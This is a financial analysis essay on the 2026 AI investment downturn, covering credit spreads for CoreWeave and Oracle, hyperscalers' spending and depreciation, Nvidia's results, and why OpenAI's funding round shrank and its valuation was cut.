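*What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt* (Owen, 2026) reports that CoreWeave's 2032 bond, which pays 9.625% a year on its face value, yielded more than 16% by 6 November. A bond's yield rises when its price falls, and at that yield, $100 of the bond's face value sells for about $77.

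Lenders can also buy a credit default swap, a contract in which the seller covers their losses if the borrower fails to pay. The yearly price of insuring CoreWeave's debt neared 1,100 basis points (11% of the amount insured) on 15 October, according to EconoTimes' *Nasdaq Drops 4.5% for Week as AI Infrastructure Debt Draws Scrutiny* (2026). If lenders would recover 40% of their money after a default, that price implies about an 18% chance of default each year, or 60% over five years. The real chance is probably lower, because sellers also charge for taking the risk.

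These prices make CoreWeave's immediate position look worse than it was. Rike and Buchanan report that 96% of CoreWeave's debt carries an interest rate of 7%, because most of its signed customers have top credit ratings. A fall in the price of its bonds doesn't change what it pays on them. Lenders would want the 15% or 16% to finance its next data centers, some of which would no longer be worth building at that rate. Michael Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, told staff that markets sometimes misunderstand new kinds of technology company, and said he was confident in the business model.

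The size of CoreWeave's debt is less certain. The company reported $35.6 billion at the end of June, while Reuters put it at about $50 billion in mid-October. CoreWeave may have borrowed more in between, or Reuters may have counted loans that the company had arranged but not yet drawn.

Lenders also became nervous about Oracle, a much older and larger company. Mills reports that about $18 billion of bank loans for one of Oracle's data center campuses had become "stressed". In late October the cost of insuring the debt of Oracle, Broadcom and SpaceX climbed to levels more typical of junk-rated borrowers, according to the Chinese finance site 金融界. On 2 November Oracle said it would raise another $20 billion by selling shares and bonds.

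OpenAI was selling shares in its autumn round, so none of these credit spreads applied to it directly. But it rents computing from CoreWeave and Oracle. If they have to pay more to borrow, they will either charge OpenAI more or build less for it.

### Falling Treasury yields and falling shares

Government bond yields can explain the start of the Nasdaq's decline but not its end. The ten-year yield fell from above 5.30% to 4.93% by 30 October. If the required return on a profit due in ten years falls by the same amount, from 9% to 8.63%, the profit's present value rises by about 3.5%. Yet the Nasdaq finished October 7.8% below its record.

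Investors might still have discounted AI profits at a higher rate if they had come to see those profits as riskier. In the same example, the extra return they wanted for risk would have had to rise by about 1.3 percentage points to outweigh the lower Treasury yield and produce a 7.8% loss. That is possible, but the cause would then be greater worry about AI rather than a higher cost of borrowing.

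By late October, falling shares were pushing government bond yields down. On 22 October, when the Nasdaq lost 2.6%, nervous investors bought government bonds and drove yields sharply lower, ABC News reported. Reporters attributed that day's fall in shares to fear of high interest rates. They could still have been right if investors were worried about the rates AI companies pay to borrow, which can rise while the government's fall. On 30 October, when the Nasdaq dropped 2.9%, investors again sought safety in bonds, and the ten-year yield fell by 0.058 percentage points, according to Kiplinger.

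Even on 14 October, when the inflation report made interest rates an obvious explanation for the selling, the connection weakened during the day. Phillips and Peck (2026), in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*, found the immediate cause "tough to pinpoint". The morning's jump in long-term Treasury yields had reversed by evening, apparently because investors worried about AI moved into safe bonds, yet the Nasdaq closed 1.9% lower.

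Oil doesn't explain Treasury yields in the last part of the month either. Brent crude rose from $100 a barrel on 7 October to $112.44 on 30 October, by which time traders expected the war to intensify after the US elections. If oil had still been driving inflation fears and yields, yields should have risen with it.

Supporters of the interest rate explanation can reply that 4.93% was still a high yield, and that high yields affect companies only when they need new loans. This is a fair point about construction, which could slow months after rates rise, but it is less convincing for share prices, because investors had known about the high yields since early October and could have sold then.

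### Whether credit spreads explain the last days

The widening of credit spreads is consistent with this explanation, because borrowing became no cheaper for AI's heaviest borrowers when government yields fell. The cost of insuring the debt of Oracle, Broadcom and SpaceX rose while Treasury yields were falling. CoreWeave's bonds yielded about as much on 6 November as in mid-October, although government yields had fallen in the second half of October.

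The losses best fit the borrowing-cost explanation in the first of the three losing weeks. CoreWeave's shares fell more than 25% that week while the Nasdaq fell 4.5%, as would be expected if investors were selling shares of companies that depended on debt.

The price of borrowed money explains the last two days of October much less well. Alphabet fell after disappointing revenue and heavy spending, and Intel after a weak forecast for personal computers. Both could have fallen without any lender turning them down. Amazon, whose free cash flow was negative by tens of billions of dollars, lost only 1.4% on 30 October. If fear of financing costs had driven that day's trading, Amazon should have fallen further. Expensive credit may have made investors less patient with Alphabet's spending, but it can't explain why its shares fell when they did.

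It is also hard to tell whether wider spreads hurt shares or falling shares widened the spreads. A company can sell new shares to repay its debts, but a lower share price makes that harder, so lenders ask for more interest. Bad news about future profits can also hurt both shares and bonds. The available reports give spreads for only a few dates and companies, too few to show whether spreads or shares moved first.

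### Too little money or too little trust

Blakeley disputes the idea that money was scarce. She argues that investors will find the money for a company if they believe it will make enough profit. A credit spread mostly reflects a lender's estimate of the risk of not being repaid, so a wide spread means lenders doubt the borrower's future income. Anyone who says that AI is a sound business but its credit is too expensive has to explain why lenders doubt that it is sound.

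Part of the explanation is that banks limit how much they risk on one industry, so a bank that already holds a lot of AI debt may refuse a good loan. Banks usually make room for new loans by passing the risk to insurers and other investors, but 金融界 reports that this had become harder. Analysts at the trading firm Citadel Securities did not predict a credit crunch, but they warned that even the technology giants could be affected, because those companies were using their balance sheets to support other companies' projects.

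Borrowing costs should have risen for safe and risky AI companies alike if lenders had mainly reached their lending limits, and the gap between the two should have widened if lenders had mainly lost trust in the weaker companies. There are signs of both. Yields rose even on the highest-rated data center bonds, and the cost of insuring the strongest companies' debt rose from a low level. But insuring CoreWeave's debt cost about eight times as much as insuring Nvidia's, according to Owen. Bank of America's analysts said in late October that capital was still ample for companies with good credit ratings and for projects guaranteed by suppliers. Lost trust in weaker borrowers therefore seems to have been the larger problem, with lenders' limits making it worse.

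Spreads can also widen for reasons that have little to do with AI's profits or the supply of money. Owen reports that CNBC linked November's increase to new political obstacles to building data centers.

Fear of a capital shortage can help cause one. When Meta explained its planned share sale, it said it had enough capital for its current needs, but a committee of its directors thought it prudent to raise money "before even more companies have absorbed available capital in the market". If other companies reason the same way, they will all try to raise money at once, including some that don't need it yet.

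## Whether AI sales are growing fast enough to pay for the spending

People who saw a bubble and people who saw a correction disagreed first about whether customers would pay enough for AI to cover the cost of the data centers. Anyone who blamed expensive credit for the decline had to assume that customers would. The best evidence is in the accounts for July to September 2026, which Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta published between 21 and 29 October. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, builds data centers on a similar scale to the others but uses them mainly for its own services.

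| | Alphabet | Amazon | Microsoft | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue growth in a year | 25% | 12% | 19% | 26% |
| Cloud revenue growth | 103% | 39% | 48% (Azure) | – |
| Capital expenditure in the quarter | $51.4 billion | $75.9 billion | $45.2 billion | $34.9 billion |
| Free cash flow | −$9.1 billion | −$42.4 billion over 12 months | Forecast to stay positive in the year to June 2027 | −$2.1 billion |
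| Spending forecast for 2026 | About $200 billion | About $220 billion | About $170 billion | $135–145 billion |

The free cash flow figures for Alphabet and Amazon cover different periods. Over 12 months, Alphabet's free cash flow was still positive at $19.7 billion, though it had dropped 73% in a year (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Microsoft was in the best position. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, gave the forecast in the table on a call with analysts (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). *Microsoft’s cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* (The Irish Times, 2026) described "a widening financial divide" among the biggest spenders.

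Amazon spent $210.7 billion on property and equipment in the 12 months to September, more than twice as much as some news reports suggested. The Associated Press wrote on 30 October that it had spent $94.8 billion, but according to Amazon (2026), that was the increase from the previous 12 months. Subtracting Amazon's free cash flow of −$42.4 billion from the $168.3 billion its operations generated gives the $210.7 billion total. The same subtraction gives $115.9 billion for the previous 12 months, which is $94.8 billion less.

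### Cloud sales

Cloud revenue is the closest available measure of demand for AI, though it also includes ordinary storage and databases. Its growth sped up at all three companies that rent out computing. Revenue at Amazon's cloud unit, AWS, grew 39.3%, up from 37% the quarter before, and Azure's growth rose from 43% to 48%. Google Cloud grew 34% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud Q3 revenue surges 34% as backlog hits $155 billion*, and 63% in early 2026, according to Capital Brief. By the third quarter of 2026 it was growing at 103%. Part of that jump came from selling complete systems of Google's own AI chips, which brings in money once rather than every month, as renting them does.

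The cloud units were also profitable. Google Cloud's operating income rose from $3.59 billion to $11.12 billion in a year, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), and AWS's rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion.

These gains look smaller when compared with the spending. Google Cloud's quarterly revenue was $15.6 billion higher than a year before, or about $62 billion at a yearly rate. Alphabet spent $160 billion on property and equipment over the same 12 months. Each dollar of spending came with about 39 cents of new yearly sales and 19 cents of new yearly operating profit. Amazon's figures were 25 cents and 12 cents.

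Those ratios include money spent on data centers that had not opened and on other things such as Amazon's robots and satellites, which makes the return look too low. But the companies had not yet deducted most of the cost of their new equipment from profit, which makes it look too high.

Customers have signed contracts for much more. Microsoft had $677 billion of commercial orders still to deliver, up 73% in a year, according to its *FY27 Q1*. Hood said demand still exceeded what Microsoft could supply. AWS had $578 billion, at least double the year before, according to the Chinese finance site 华尔街见闻.

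But some of the largest orders come from AI developers that depend on investors. OpenAI's $138 billion agreement with Amazon equals almost a quarter of AWS's undelivered orders, before subtracting what OpenAI has already used. Anthropic has promised to pay Microsoft at least $44.9 billion between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses the computing. Cloud companies will collect the full value of such contracts only if the developers can earn or raise the money.

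New orders at Microsoft were also 12% lower than a year earlier, when it signed an unusually large Azure contract, according to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026). One big customer can distort year-on-year comparisons in either direction.

### Search and advertising

Alphabet and Meta also use AI in their advertising businesses, where the return is harder to see. Google Search revenue grew 19% in the first quarter, 17% in the second and 12% in the third, below the 15% analysts had expected, according to *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Yet Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, said the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years and credited AI. If searches did grow that fast, revenue per search must have grown more slowly than before. Clicks on Google's ads rose 8% in the third quarter, compared with 11% over the first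 nine months of the year, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026).

David Wagner, a portfolio manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, wrote that Google Cloud had done what it was supposed to do and that "the problem is everything else". Some investors feared that people would use AI in place of Google's search engine. Alphabet's 12.6% fall on 29 October is ambiguous evidence about demand for AI, because strong demand could hurt search, Alphabet's most profitable business, while helping its cloud business.

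Meta's revenue grew 26%, beating forecasts, but its costs rose 68%, according to Meta (2026). Much of the increase in costs came from a settlement of about $10 billion over harm to teenagers. Without it, costs would have risen by about 36%. Meta's AI may well be selling more advertising, but through September its expenses were growing faster than its revenue, even excluding the settlement.

Amazon's retail sales were weak partly because it held its Prime Day sale in the second quarter in most large countries in 2026, after holding it in the third quarter in 2025. Without that change, its total revenue would have grown by about 16% instead of 12%.

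### Why profit rose while cash fell

Alphabet's operating income rose 30% in a year, while its free cash flow fell from $24.5 billion to −$9.1 billion. Alphabet pays for chips up front but deducts their cost from profit over several years, as depreciation. In the third quarter it paid $51.4 billion for property and equipment and recorded only $8.4 billion of depreciation, mostly on earlier purchases. The other $43 billion will reduce profit in later years.

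Higher capital expenditure accounts for $27.4 billion of the $33.5 billion fall in Alphabet's quarterly free cash flow. The rest came from its operations, which generated less cash than a year before, partly because Alphabet was building up inventory, which grew from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in nine months. Rijo notes that Alphabet did not explain the increase, though it had begun selling its own chip systems.

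Net income, the final profit after taxes, is less useful here because it includes gains and losses on the hyperscalers' stakes in other companies. Alphabet's net income fell 24%, largely because its investments lost $8.7 billion in the quarter after gaining $10.7 billion a year before. The analyst Luke Lango attributed the loss to Alphabet's stake in SpaceX and called it "accounting noise". Amazon's net income fell because it had booked a $9.5 billion gain on its Anthropic shares in 2025. Microsoft's net income rose 32%, or 18% excluding its investments in OpenAI.

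### The same chips over three years and over six

Companies estimate how long their chips will last, and the estimate changes the profit they report. Suppose a cloud company buys $100 billion of chips, which earn $30 billion a year after electricity and other running costs. The chips work for six years and are then worthless. The table shows what the company would report, before tax, if it assumed a six-year life or a three-year one.

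| Year | Cash | Profit, assuming six years | Profit, assuming three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$70.0 billion | $13.3 billion | −$3.3 billion |
| 2 | $30.0 billion | $13.3 billion | −$3.3 billion |
| 3 | $30.0 billion | $13.3 billion | −$3.3 billion |
| 4 | $30.0 billion | $13.3 billion | $30.0 billion |
| 5 | $30.0 billion | $13.3 billion | $30.0 billion |
| 6 | $30.0 billion | $13.3 billion | $30.0 billion |
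| Total | $80.0 billion | $80.0 billion | $80.0 billion |

If the company depreciates its chips over six years, it records an expense of $16.7 billion a year and reports a healthy profit from the start. If it depreciates them over three years, it records $33.3 billion a year and reports three years of losses, although it has the same chips, customers and cash. Total profit is the same in both cases because the estimate only changes when the profit is reported.

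How long the chips actually earn money is more important. If newer models make them worthless after three years, the company collects $90 billion on a $100 billion purchase and loses $10 billion. If it had assumed they would last six years, it would still report a $13.3 billion profit in each of the first two years. In the third, it would have to write off the $50 billion left on its books and report a $36.7 billion loss.

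The estimate of how long equipment lasts makes a visible difference even at a company as profitable as Microsoft. Hood said about three quarters of its $45.2 billion in quarterly capital expenditure went on short-lived equipment such as memory chips. At that rate, Microsoft would buy about $136 billion of such equipment in a year. Depreciation on it would be $22.6 billion a year over six years, or $45.2 billion a year over three. The difference equals about 12% of Microsoft's yearly operating profit at the third-quarter rate.

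### How much growth would be enough

A company that buys equipment at a steady rate eventually records as much depreciation each year as it spends. If Alphabet kept spending $51.4 billion a quarter until all its older equipment had worn out, and nothing else changed, its operating profit of $40.6 billion would become a loss of $2.4 billion. Alphabet therefore needs years of growth to maintain its current profit.

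Gerut reports that Alphabet's capital expenditure will rise to about $300 billion in 2027, or $75 billion a quarter. If it stayed at that level, depreciation would eventually reach about $75 billion a quarter too. Alphabet would then have to raise its quarterly profit before depreciation from $48.9 billion to $115.6 billion to earn the same operating profit as today.

If the equipment lasts six years on average, Alphabet has about six years to do that and needs growth of a little over 15% a year. If the equipment lasts three years, it needs 33% a year. Its profit before depreciation grew by about 33% in the year to September, so growth could slow considerably if the equipment lasts six years, but not at all if it lasts three. Buildings last much longer than chips, which makes the target easier to reach. But reaching it would only keep profit level, with no return on the extra money.

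Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that AWS would grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Two years of 40% growth would raise its annual sales from $184 billion to about $361 billion. At its current profit margin of 39%, its annual operating profit would rise by about $68 billion. Amazon will spend at least $440 billion over 2026 and 2027, since it expects to spend much more in 2027 than in 2026, so each dollar spent would add at most 15 cents to annual profit. That would be a good return on equipment that lasts. But AWS would have to keep its margin while depreciation rose quickly, and *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) does not indicate that Jassy promised that.

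AI sales are growing fast enough that the spending could plausibly pay off, but they have not yet covered it. The optimists are right only if sales keep growing rapidly for several more years and the chips last that long.

### Two opposite fears

The Associated Press reported that investors in late October feared the hyperscalers would spend too much, but also that they would spend too little. Hundreds of billions of dollars of investment might not produce enough profit, which was a reason to sell Alphabet or Amazon. High interest rates might also slow data center construction, which was a reason to sell chipmakers.

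If the hyperscalers cut their spending, their own shareholders would be relieved, but the chipmakers' shareholders would be hurt. Because the Nasdaq contains both groups of companies, neither a cut nor an increase is clearly good for the index. Both groups of shareholders would be reassured only if the people and businesses that use AI spent more on it.

Amazon's results show how differently the two groups could respond to the same news. Its shares fell 7% in evening trading on 29 October, when investors saw how much cash it had used. It then confirmed its plan for 2026 and said it would spend significantly more in 2027. By the close on 30 October, its shares had fallen much less than AMD's or Nvidia's. Amazon's plan was, on its face, good news for both chipmakers because it implied more orders, but it did not reassure their investors, who had been frightened that day by Intel's weak forecast.

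None of the other three had announced a cut either. Alphabet confirmed its forecast. Microsoft expected to spend more than $50 billion in the next quarter, and Meta raised the low end of its spending forecast by $5 billion, according to Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*. She also cites a forecast by Melissa Otto of S&P Global that technology companies' spending on infrastructure would rise by about half in 2027, to $1.2 trillion. Anyone who sold chip shares because they feared lower spending was betting that the companies would abandon these plans or stop spending soon afterwards. Alphabet would find it hard to stop quickly because it has $1.08 trillion of commitments extending past 2031, according to its quarterly filing.

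Microsoft's shares rose by about 2.5% in evening trading after it reported cash spending 14.3% below analysts' forecasts and faster Azure growth than they expected, but the shares slipped the next day. The initial rise does not prove that investors rewarded restraint. Microsoft had spent less because outside suppliers delivered computing capacity late, and the Azure growth may also have lifted the shares.

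Both groups of shareholders would be right to worry if events followed the order that the bubble view predicts, with hyperscalers spending too much in 2026 and 2027 and then cutting their orders in 2028.

### Nvidia's November results

Nvidia reported on 17 November that its revenue had doubled in a year to $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. It reported $107.6 billion in data center revenue and $65.3 billion in net income. These were its first results since Jensen Huang stepped down as chief executive, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). The results show that Nvidia's customers had not cut their purchases by late October, although they would have ordered many of the chips months earlier.

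But Nvidia's sales are its customers' costs. Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of its data center products, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That figure shows how much they were willing to invest, and it would be the same whether the chips later earned large profits or sat idle.

Accounting rules even let buyer and seller together report a profit on such a purchase before any user has paid for what the chips produce. At its average gross margin of 74.8%, Nvidia made about $45 billion on those sales and could report all of it immediately. If the hyperscalers spread the cost over six years, they would record only about $2.5 billion as an expense in the first quarter of use, so the two sides' combined profit would be over $42 billion higher that quarter. In later quarters the buyers' depreciation continues, and Nvidia needs new orders to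 earn the same again. Cisco's strong sales after the dot-com peak were misleading for a similar reason.

Another reason for doubt is that more than half of the growth in Nvidia's data center sales came from customers other than the hyperscalers. Sales to these AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses nearly tripled to $47.5 billion, while sales to hyperscalers rose by about 70%. The group includes the neoclouds, which depend much more on borrowed money than the hyperscalers do.

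Nvidia's forecast of about $130 billion for the next quarter is also less impressive than it looks, because that quarter has an extra week. Per week, the forecast is only about 4% higher than the third quarter's revenue, whereas total revenue had just grown 20% in one quarter. The actual figure could well be higher, since Nvidia left out any sales of data center chips to China and companies often forecast cautiously.

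Nvidia is betting on much more growth. The purchases it has promised to make from its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the quarter. The new total is more than three times its annual cost of goods sold at the third-quarter rate. If its customers cut back, Nvidia would still owe its suppliers.

### Which figures would settle the question

The most useful figure would be the cloud units' operating profit once depreciation fully reflects the spending. If margins at AWS and Google Cloud hold through 2027 and 2028 while depreciation multiplies, the spending will have begun to earn a return. If margins shrink while sales keep growing, customers want AI but don't pay enough to cover its cost. The next results are due in early 2027, when Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet's finance chief, has promised more detail on the company's capital expenditure. Another quarter will show which way margins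 are moving, but most of the equipment bought in 2026 will still have years of depreciation ahead of it.

If the hyperscalers' free cash flow turned positive while spending stayed high, that would be strong evidence that AI sales are growing fast enough to pay for the spending. A rise that came from cutting orders would show only that the hyperscalers can protect their finances. Jassy's forecast for AWS is easier to test because Amazon should report its 2027 results in early 2028 and its 2028 results a year later.

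Investors would also need to know how much cloud revenue comes from customers who pay from their own earnings, which the hyperscalers' headline results don't show.

How long the chips last will take the longest to establish. If those installed in 2026 last only three years, that will be clear by 2029, but nobody can confirm a six-year life before 2032. A large write-off, or a hyperscaler's decision to shorten the chip lifetimes it assumes in its accounts, would be an earlier sign of a short life.

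## Whether falling share prices caused OpenAI's cut

Falling share prices are a better explanation for the size of OpenAI's round, which was smaller than it wanted, than for its lower valuation. The cause of the cut matters to the argument about a bubble. If the sell-off scared investors away from OpenAI, the Nasdaq's decline and the smaller round were parts of the same event, but if OpenAI's own losses put them off, its trouble is weak evidence about other AI companies.

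### How a fall in listed shares reaches a private company

Private companies' shares don't trade on an exchange, so buyers estimate their value from similar listed companies. Suppose listed software companies trade at 20 times their yearly revenue. Buyers might then value a private software company with $5 million of revenue at $100 million. If the listed shares fall 10%, to 18 times revenue, the private company's value drops to $90 million, although nothing about its business has changed. This comparison was harder for OpenAI in October because its closest rival, Anthropic, had not yet listed. Buyers had to look at chipmakers and cloud companies instead.

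Losses on listed shares also leave funds with less room for private ones, because many funds limit how much of their money they put into private companies. For example, a fund with a 20% limit might hold $80 million of listed shares and $20 million of private ones. If its listed shares fell 7.8%, as the Nasdaq did by 30 October, the fund would be worth $93.8 million and private companies would make up 21.3% of it. It would be over its limit without having bought anything, and might have to skip the next round.

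Investors also consider the price at which they will eventually sell. Someone who wants a return of 20% a year and expects OpenAI to list in a year at $1.68 trillion will invest at a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion today. If a weak market lowers the expected listing value to $1.5 trillion, that limit falls to $1.25 trillion. A delay has a similar effect, even if share prices haven't moved. If the investor still expects $1.68 trillion but has to wait six months longer, the limit is $1.28 trillion.

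Paul Gompers and Josh Lerner studied the first two effects in *Money Chasing Deals?* (2000), using more than 4,000 venture capital investments from 1987 to 1995. After allowing for differences between the companies, they found that private valuations rose by 15% to 35% when listed shares doubled in value, and by 7% to 21% when the money flowing into venture funds doubled.

Private valuations therefore moved with public share prices, but by much less. At the rates Gompers and Lerner found, the Nasdaq's fall of about 6% by 22 October would lower a private valuation by only 1% to 3%. OpenAI's valuation probably follows the stock market more closely than startups' valuations did in the 1990s, because OpenAI is far larger and closer to going public.

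A headline valuation can also hide part of a price change. New investors often get rights that older shareholders lack, such as being repaid first if the company is sold at a low price. In *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2020), Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev modeled these rights at 135 private US companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. On average, the reported valuation was 48% higher than their estimate of the company's value. A company under pressure can offer new investors better rights without lowering its headline price. OpenAI has not published the rights attached to its autumn shares, so the real price cut could be larger than 11%.

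### Whether the price cut fits the timing

The Nasdaq fell too late to explain why investors valued OpenAI at less than it had hoped. They had proposed a valuation of about $1.2 trillion three weeks before the index reached its record high, and the final valuation was slightly higher.

But the early proposal wasn't a final offer, and the Financial Times had warned in September that the figure could change in the coming months (Dina, 2026, *An ill-advised moment to go public*). In a calm market, investors might have raised their bid to $1.3 trillion or $1.4 trillion. The sell-off would then have cost OpenAI money, even though its final price was above the first proposal.

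The reports from the week of the cut also don't fit the market explanation well. On 19 October, Reuters reported that OpenAI was seeking a valuation above $1.4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Reported OpenAI Funding Talks Put $1.25 Trillion Contract in Focus* (2026). The Nasdaq had closed the previous Friday 5.3% below its record. On 22 October, CNBC put the valuation at $1.25 trillion, and the index was 5.8% below its record. So OpenAI seems to have kept its target valuation through most of the fall, then cut it by 11% when the index had barely fallen further. However, negotiations take time, and Reuters' sources may have been describing terms that OpenAI was about to drop.

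Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, denied that there had been a price cut. *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026) reports her saying on television that the higher figure came from a media report and never from OpenAI. Her account is hard to reconcile with reports by Bloomberg, Reuters and the Financial Times, which all had sources who described a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The backers who resented hearing the lower valuation described as a benefit must also have heard a higher one first.

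### Whether it fits the size

If OpenAI's valuation had fallen by the same percentage as the Nasdaq between 6 and 22 October, it would have dropped from $1.4 trillion to $1.32 trillion. That would account for about $80 billion of the $150 billion cut. The table shows the same calculation for other dates and measures.

| Measure | Fall | $1.4 trillion would become |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq, 6 to 21 October | 3.2% | $1.35 trillion |
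| Nasdaq, 6 to 22 October | 5.8% | $1.32 trillion |
| Nasdaq, 6 to 30 October | 7.8% | $1.29 trillion |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, October | 15.4% | $1.18 trillion |
| Nvidia, month to 6 November | 21.4% | $1.10 trillion |

The first row may be the fairest, because OpenAI and its investors had probably settled on $1.25 trillion before the market closed on 22 October, the day CNBC reported it. In that row, the Nasdaq's fall accounts for less than a third of the cut. Even that is a high estimate, because it measures the fall from the day of the record, and Bloomberg had reported the $1.4 trillion target a week before the record, when the index was lower.

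The fall in chip shares, however, supports the view that the market decline caused the cut. OpenAI depends on AI far more than the average Nasdaq company does, so its value should move more than the index. To explain the whole cut, its value would have had to fall a little less than twice as much as the index, which is easy to believe when Nvidia fell by 21.4% in a month. But both chip figures cover days after 22 October, so they include losses that investors could not have known about when the price changed.

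This test can therefore rule out only the simplest version of the claim, in which OpenAI's value fell in line with the Nasdaq. It can't show how much of the cut the market caused, because nobody knows how sensitive OpenAI's value is to share prices. OpenAI's shares trade only once every few months, which gives too few prices to measure that sensitivity.

After 22 October, OpenAI's price stopped following the market. By 27 November the Nasdaq was 12.6% below its record, which by the same calculation would have valued OpenAI at $1.22 trillion, but the company was still selling shares at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Investors who had already paid $11 billion at that valuation would have been angry if others had paid less a few weeks later.

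### Why the amount fell too

The evidence that the sell-off reduced the amount of money is more direct. Some investors cut their commitments as AI shares fell, according to *OpenAI cuts its funding round target to $20bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026). Their deadline for a final decision came at the end of two days in which the Nasdaq lost 4.2%.

A fall of a few percent in share prices could remove a third of OpenAI's funding target because OpenAI had fixed its price and investors could only decide how much to buy. Suppose a fund thinks OpenAI is worth $1.27 trillion and is willing to buy at $1.25 trillion. If a bad week lowers its estimate by 2%, to about $1.24 trillion, it no longer has a reason to buy. When many investors' estimates are just above the price, a small fall in the market can remove a lot of money from the round.

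Investors had another reason to hesitate that same week. On Monday 26 October, Anthropic published the documents for its stock market listing. Investors considering OpenAI could now read a detailed account of its main rival's finances, and could wait a few weeks to buy Anthropic's shares instead. Reuters had reported that OpenAI wanted to finish its round before Anthropic listed, because both companies were approaching some of the same investors. According to EconoTimes, some of those investors saw OpenAI's hurry as an attempt to get money that might otherwise go to Anthropic.

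Other AI companies were also looking for money. Blakeley writes that the hyperscalers had sold more than $350 billion of bonds during the year. Some funds that buy shares can't buy bonds, but large insurers and sovereign funds can buy either, so shares and bonds compete for some of the same money.

OpenAI was still struggling to find buyers a month later. Investors frightened only by the last two days of October had time to calm down and commit in November. The market was weak in November too, so the sell-off may still have been a cause, but the continued difficulty suggests that some investors had objections to OpenAI itself.

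### OpenAI's losses and its rival

OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was about $13.5 billion, or $4.5 billion a month. At that rate, the $11 billion from the first close would cover less than two and a half months, and the full $20 billion less than four and a half. The money could last longer, because an operating loss usually includes pay in shares, which doesn't use cash. Still, buyers of the autumn shares could expect OpenAI to seek more money soon, and each new sale of shares would leave them with a smaller part of the company.

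OpenAI was not about to run out of money. Even without the $35 billion that Amazon had promised conditionally, the March round came to $87 billion, enough to cover more than six quarters of such losses if investors had paid in all of it. According to 鲍 in *相差200亿！OpenAI营收被爆巨大预期差*, Friar had called the company well capitalized around the start of October. The same article puts OpenAI's total expected losses up to 2030 at about $280 billion, 14 times what it was now trying to raise. Kitson notes that borrowing the difference would be expensive because OpenAI has no official credit rating.

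The comparison with Anthropic made these losses look worse. Landymore reports that OpenAI's operating loss in that quarter was larger than all of Anthropic's operating losses since its founding combined. The claim is true only of operating losses. Anthropic's listing documents show a net loss of $42 billion for 2025, according to 鲍, and a net loss can include large accounting charges unrelated to running the business. Mills (2026) points out in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that Anthropic had also told investors it made an operating profit in the second quarter, though that figure left out the cost of paying employees in shares.

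Anthropic's revenue also passed OpenAI's for the first time in the second quarter, at $11.5 billion against $6.7 billion, according to KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*. One investor in both companies told the Financial Times that "the biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI".

Losses alone can't explain why OpenAI found it harder to raise money in October than in March, because it was also losing money in March and still got promises of $122 billion. By October, Anthropic had overtaken it in revenue, and investors could buy Anthropic's shares on an exchange. OpenAI had also reportedly paused the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which had not met the company's own safety standards, and investors had begun to distrust OpenAI's figures.

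### The $20 billion difference in revenue

In September OpenAI gave investors two different figures for its annualized revenue, which is usually one month's revenue multiplied by 12. At one event it indicated nearly $70 billion for that month, but in documents for its financial backers it said almost $50 billion.

The two figures reflected different ways of counting sales through partners, not a collapse in OpenAI's sales. Mills explains that if a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for an AI service, Anthropic counts the full $100 as revenue and records the provider's share as an expense, while OpenAI counts only its own share of certain partner sales. US accounting rules allow both methods, depending on the company's role in the sale. OpenAI had produced the higher figure because investors wanted a direct comparison with Anthropic.

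The choice of method matters much more for OpenAI than for Anthropic. Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16% of what it earns through them, and those sales made up half of its 2025 revenue, according to a Reuters analysis that KSL carried. Counting only its own share would therefore lower Anthropic's revenue by about 8%, while the same change would lower OpenAI's by almost 30%.

Investors evidently didn't treat the lower figure as a collapse in sales. A valuation of $1.4 trillion is 20 times annualized revenue of $70 billion. If buyers had applied the same multiple to $50 billion, they would have valued OpenAI at $1 trillion. The actual cut was much smaller, so most of them probably understood the accounting or had never relied on the $70 billion figure.

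The confusion still did harm. Landymore reports that investors were frustrated by how little they could see of OpenAI's finances. Kitson reports that critics called its annualized figures ambiguous and questioned its nonbinding spending commitments. Buyers who can't check a seller's numbers usually ask for a discount or buy less.

### OpenAI's reply, and what investors were paying for

In reply to the Financial Times' December report, OpenAI said that annualized revenue had risen 70% in the third quarter and that the number of business customers had doubled. Its October presentation to investors had put third-quarter revenue growth at 77%, according to Wheatley (2026), in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*. In its reply, OpenAI also claimed 1.2 billion weekly users, nearly 100 million of them paying subscribers, and forecast that revenue would rise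 from $35 billion in 2026 to $105 billion in 2027.

The table shows OpenAI's valuation as a multiple of its revenue, before and after the cut.

| Revenue | Amount | At $1.4 trillion | At $1.25 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| September annualized, OpenAI's method | $50 billion | 28 | 25 |
| September annualized, Anthropic's method | $70 billion | 20 | 18 |
| 2026 forecast | $35 billion | 40 | 36 |
| 2027 forecast | $105 billion | 13 | 12 |

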